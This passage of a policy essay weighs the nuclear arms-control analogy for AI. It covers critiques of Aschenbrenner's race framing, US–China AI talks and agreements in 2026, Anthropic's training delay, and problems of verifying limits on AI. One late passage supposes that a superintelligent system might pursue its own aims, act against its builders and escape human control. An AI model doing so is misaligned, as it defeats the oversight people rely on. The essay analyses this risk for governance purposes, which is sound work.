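Critics have answered with Sears's theory that joint restraint usually fails when states treat a rival country, rather than the technology, as the threat. They argue that essays like Aschenbrenner's help create the race those essays describe. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and Americans in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" when the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. If officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe that finishing second means destruction, each side will hurry whether or not the other is close.

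The critics also doubt that a government would use its lead to work on safety. Officials who had poured money into AI because they believed survival depended on speed would have to decide, at the most tense moment, that it was safe to wait. American factories kept making bombs throughout the 1946 talks on international control, which supports this doubt.

Spies could also shorten the lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet agents got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would probably be close behind and leave them little time. In another, Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found closely matched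 competitors particularly dangerous. This supports Aschenbrenner, because it is a reason to prefer a long lead if someone can keep it.

The critics' most serious objection is that a race to superintelligence could cause a war. If superintelligence could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished building it. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". The critics reply that both governments would then be better off agreeing not to build superintelligence, and that neither would have to surrender an existing weapon. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union would have had to give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. An AI agreement's advantage over the Baruch Plan shrinks as AI systems improve, because a country that already has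 the more powerful system has more to lose from a freeze.

The critics show that joint restraint would be better than a race, but they don't show that it is attainable. If China would go on building in secret whatever the United States did, American restraint would only give China the lead. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the same argument about the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov later agreed that Stalin would not have stopped. The critics are right that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words, calling such proposals "clearly not the way". But anyone who proposes a joint pause also has to explain how each government would know that the other had paused.

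The nuclear record does not fully support either side. Aschenbrenner writes that America first led in nuclear technology and then persuaded others to accept nonproliferation, which he calls "the only path that's been shown to work". But the American lead was most decisive from 1945 to 1949, when international control failed. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. Bohr also warned in 1945 that other countries might see a late offer as coercion, and Chinese leaders could easily see the deal Aschenbrenner proposes that way.

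The treaties also complicate the critics' case, because Washington and Moscow signed them while each still regarded the other as its main enemy. Treating the rival country as the threat may rule out ambitious forms of control, but it did not prevent narrower limits.

### How far the public and governments have accepted the danger

A framing's acceptance is measured by whether people believe it, whether a government adopts it as policy, and whether rivals accept a limit that requires sacrifice because of it.

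Many Americans think AI is dangerous. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought progress was too slow.

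These results are about as strong as those of the 1945 polls on the bomb, and they have the same weakness. People can be concerned about a danger without giving it priority, and neither figure measures what Americans would give up to reduce it. In the 1950s most Americans opposed stopping hydrogen bomb tests alone but favoured a ban that included Russia. Americans today might answer questions about slowing AI the same way.

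Some people who build AI are also alarmed. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, resigned in protest that September. A senior safety researcher there estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

In policy, Britain has gone furthest towards treating AI itself as the threat. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but there is no treaty text yet.

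American policy is harder to classify. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the law and national security website Lawfare, describes two measures from June. An executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Someone who feared the technology could welcome both measures. But export controls govern what foreigners can obtain, so they fit the fear of a rival at least as well.

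### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The official American account mentioned "standard guardrails", but The Next Web reported that the two governments had not publicly agreed what these would cover. The governments also described their wider relationship as one of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their official accounts and found that they meant different things by the term.

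American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 24 September he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Before Xi spoke, Trump had also posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean he still opposed new restrictions.

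During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Official Chinese accounts in English did not adopt it.

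Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that officials would exchange methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, agreeing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

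The Shenzhen agreement does not pass the third step of acceptance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Nobody has said which operations count as major, or how one country could tell whether a person in the other had made the decision. The agreement may also not require either side to give up much, since few generals want to let software run a war.

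Washington was also acting on fear of China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent discussed the new limits and the military agreement in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

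### Why one company's delay is not restraint between rivals

The costliest restraint so far has come from companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would scale back too. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), reporting that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and make sure the model would behave as intended. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

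Anthropic gave up something valuable, so the delay is good evidence that its leaders believe in the danger. But no rival had to do anything in return, and Anthropic can resume whenever it likes. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. When Amodei announced the September slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. A company that holds this view will find it hard to wait for long unless Chinese companies wait too.

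The closest nuclear parallel to Anthropic's delay is the Soviet Union's announcement in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The United States went ahead with its summer tests, and the pause became mutual only that November, when all three nuclear powers observed it. Anthropic's delay could also lead others to follow, but a slowdown by two American companies would still not be a limit between the United States and China.

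### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

Six conditions help explain when the superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons. Some look easier to meet for AI than they were in the Cold War, and others look harder.

Shared vulnerability is harder to establish. By the 1960s each superpower knew that the other could destroy it. An AI system that escaped human control could threaten both countries wherever it came from, but the analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely that is. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to base stability on a different vulnerability. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power would not bid for dominance because the other could sabotage its data centres. This could work only if each government knew when its rival was getting close to dominance and could attack its computers without starting a war.

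A country that expects to stay ahead also has less reason to feel vulnerable. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips. That month *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. Aschenbrenner had predicted in 2024 that power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, so the estimate counts against his account of how China would catch up.

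Epoch AI's estimate is better evidence of a lasting lead than Groves had when he predicted a twenty-year atomic monopoly, because outsiders can examine and dispute it. But Groves went wrong partly by assuming that the Soviet Union could not overcome a uranium shortage, and an official today could make the same mistake about chips. Chinese companies might use their chips more efficiently, rent others abroad or steal a finished model. Epoch AI also compared two sites, not two countries, and a gap in computing power is not the same as a gap in what models can do. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the strongest American ones.

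A large American lead in AI could make both countries less willing to agree to limits. Americans may see little need for them, while the Chinese government could regard a freeze as a way to keep China behind. The Soviet Union had the same reason to reject a freeze on missiles in 1964, when the United States had several times as many.

AI may cause visible harm more easily than nuclear weapons did, but that harm may not have the same effect. Fallout injured people in peacetime, and anyone who feared it could blame the tests. People are already using AI in cyberattacks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents from September 2026, according to the news site CyberScoop. But someone chose to carry out each attack, so an official can blame the attacker or the country that built the model. Bessent did this when he cited attacks as a reason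 to stay ahead of China. Fallout also had a specific remedy, which was to end open-air tests, but no single activity causes most of the harm from AI.

Most limits on AI are harder to verify from outside. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show what a computer is doing, and software is easy to copy. Many of the works that Hatz reviews therefore propose monitoring chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. One of them, by Mauricio Baker, argues that if governments concentrate on chips and prepare early enough, verification might become no harder than what negotiators managed for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controlling chips, point out that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. Once someone releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, controls on chips come too late to stop others from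 using it.

Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger suggests that outsiders can learn roughly how large a data centre is. A limit on total computing power would therefore be easier to check than a rule about what companies may train. To check the training itself, inspectors would probably have to see valuable secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described. Jeffrey Ding found in his study of American cooperation on nuclear safety that sharing complex technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

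The talks raise a milder version of this problem. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that discussions of AI safety could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses. They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but a Chinese official could take it as a reason to say little in them, much as Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying.

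Governments can exchange AI testing methods, report accidents and keep people in charge of military operations without giving up any important capability. The nuclear test ban was similarly modest. A limit on training the most powerful systems would require a much greater sacrifice, especially if a few months could be decisive. It would also affect companies and scientists who have nothing to do with weapons.

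The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from third parties, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in 1968. Analysts told ABC News that terrorists who used AI could endanger both countries, and Aschenbrenner fears that North Korea or Iran could steal a model and use it to develop weapons. Enforcement would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because a country needed large plants and scarce materials to build a bomb, but a small group can copy model weights. Companies in the United States, China and other countries already publish the weights of capable models, so both governments would have to restrict their own companies as well as outsiders. Hatz describes the criticism that a "club" of advanced states would deepen global inequality, which resembles the complaint that countries without the bomb made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

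Cold War crises sometimes made leaders more afraid of their rival and sometimes more afraid of the weapons, and an AI accident could have either effect. If a faulty system shut down a Chinese power grid, officials there might first suspect an American attack, and the incident channel could help them find out what had happened. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban crisis, so the United States and China would have an advantage if their channel were working before a crisis. A crisis over Taiwan would be especially dangerous because so much of the world's advanced chip production is there. Aschenbrenner compares this to having most of the world's uranium deposits in Berlin in 1960.

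### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies are developing AI, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to bind companies that compete for customers and investors. This difference may be smaller than it looks. The United States forced a company to withdraw its best models in June 2026, and the Chinese government has at least as much power over its companies.

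AI's wide civilian use is a bigger obstacle. More than a billion people use AI, so broad restrictions would affect offices, schools and hospitals. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced a similar problem, since making reactor fuel involved much the same work as making bombs. But there was almost no nuclear power industry in 1946, so their plan would have disrupted little business.

Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a company's software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Negotiators of the 1987 intermediate-range missile treaty dealt with a similar problem by using a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. Nobody has yet built a comparable device for AI, but Hatz cites work by Hickey that recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish.

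Several of the works in the review argue that governments lack the consensus that supported early nuclear diplomacy because AI has not produced a shared shock like Hiroshima. But although Hiroshima produced agreement about the bomb's power, the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on international control. A comparable AI disaster might persuade people that the technology is dangerous and still leave the United States and China arguing over who should stop first.

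The greatest difference between AI and the bomb is that an AI system might act against the people who built it. A bomb has no aims, so deterrence only has to influence the leaders who control it. If a superintelligent system pursued its own aims, a treaty between governments could not bind it, and the country that won the race might be the first to suffer. This possibility makes the technology-as-threat framing stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, but it is also easier to doubt. Nobody in 1946 seriously questioned whether atomic bombs would explode, whereas an official who doubts that AI could escape control will see only a powerful tool that China must not get first.

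In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They expect it to disrupt society through complex and uncertain chains of effects, and point to disinformation and political polarization as harms already under way. They warn that treating AI as a single sudden catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Their comparison fits gradual harms well, but it fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's fear of a decisive military advantage or the fear that a powerful system will escape control.

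Hatz replies to the sceptics that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and shows that governments once considered very ambitious proposals. It can also show what will not work, as when scholars explain why inspectors modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could not keep track of software. These uses are reasonable, but they do not let anyone predict from the Cold War whether the United States and China will reach an agreement.

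### Managing AI without an emergency

Some critics of Aschenbrenner point to a third approach, in which governments regulate AI without declaring it an existential threat to the nation or to humanity. In the tannery example, the mayor would ask for a new filter in next year's budget without using emergency powers. The critics fear that talk of national survival would lead governments to make decisions in secret, as they did with atomic energy, and to sideline people who want to slow down. Hobson and Corry's warning about emergency powers also applies to appeals made in humanity's name.

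Nuclear power offers several models for this kind of regulation, and Hatz finds that the scholars who study them are fairly optimistic. A government could require developers to show that a system's risks are below a set level before they train or release it. A regulator with technical expertise could check their work throughout the system's life. Special liability rules could make the operator responsible for damage and require it to carry insurance. Companies could decide in advance which failures they must report, so that others learn from accidents and near misses. A government can adopt all of these measures without another country's consent, which is a large advantage over a treaty.

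People who doubt both kinds of warning about AI might also prefer this approach. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls visions of a race for AGI "hardly more reassuring" than visions of a robot apocalypse. A regulator can require tests and accident reports without deciding which vision is right.

Ordinary regulation may be too slow or too mild. Legislatures take years to write rules, and AI systems change within months. Regulators can learn from accidents that leave time to recover, but not from one that kills everyone. Companies and officials can also oppose any national rule by arguing that it will help China, so the argument about the rival can return even when nobody has declared an emergency.

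The United States and China have partly used this approach. They held their September dialogue on AI within their trade talks, and exchanging testing methods would be routine technical cooperation. Officials could agree to these steps without deciding whether the greater danger is the technology or the other country. Neither step limits the systems that most worry Aschenbrenner and his critics.
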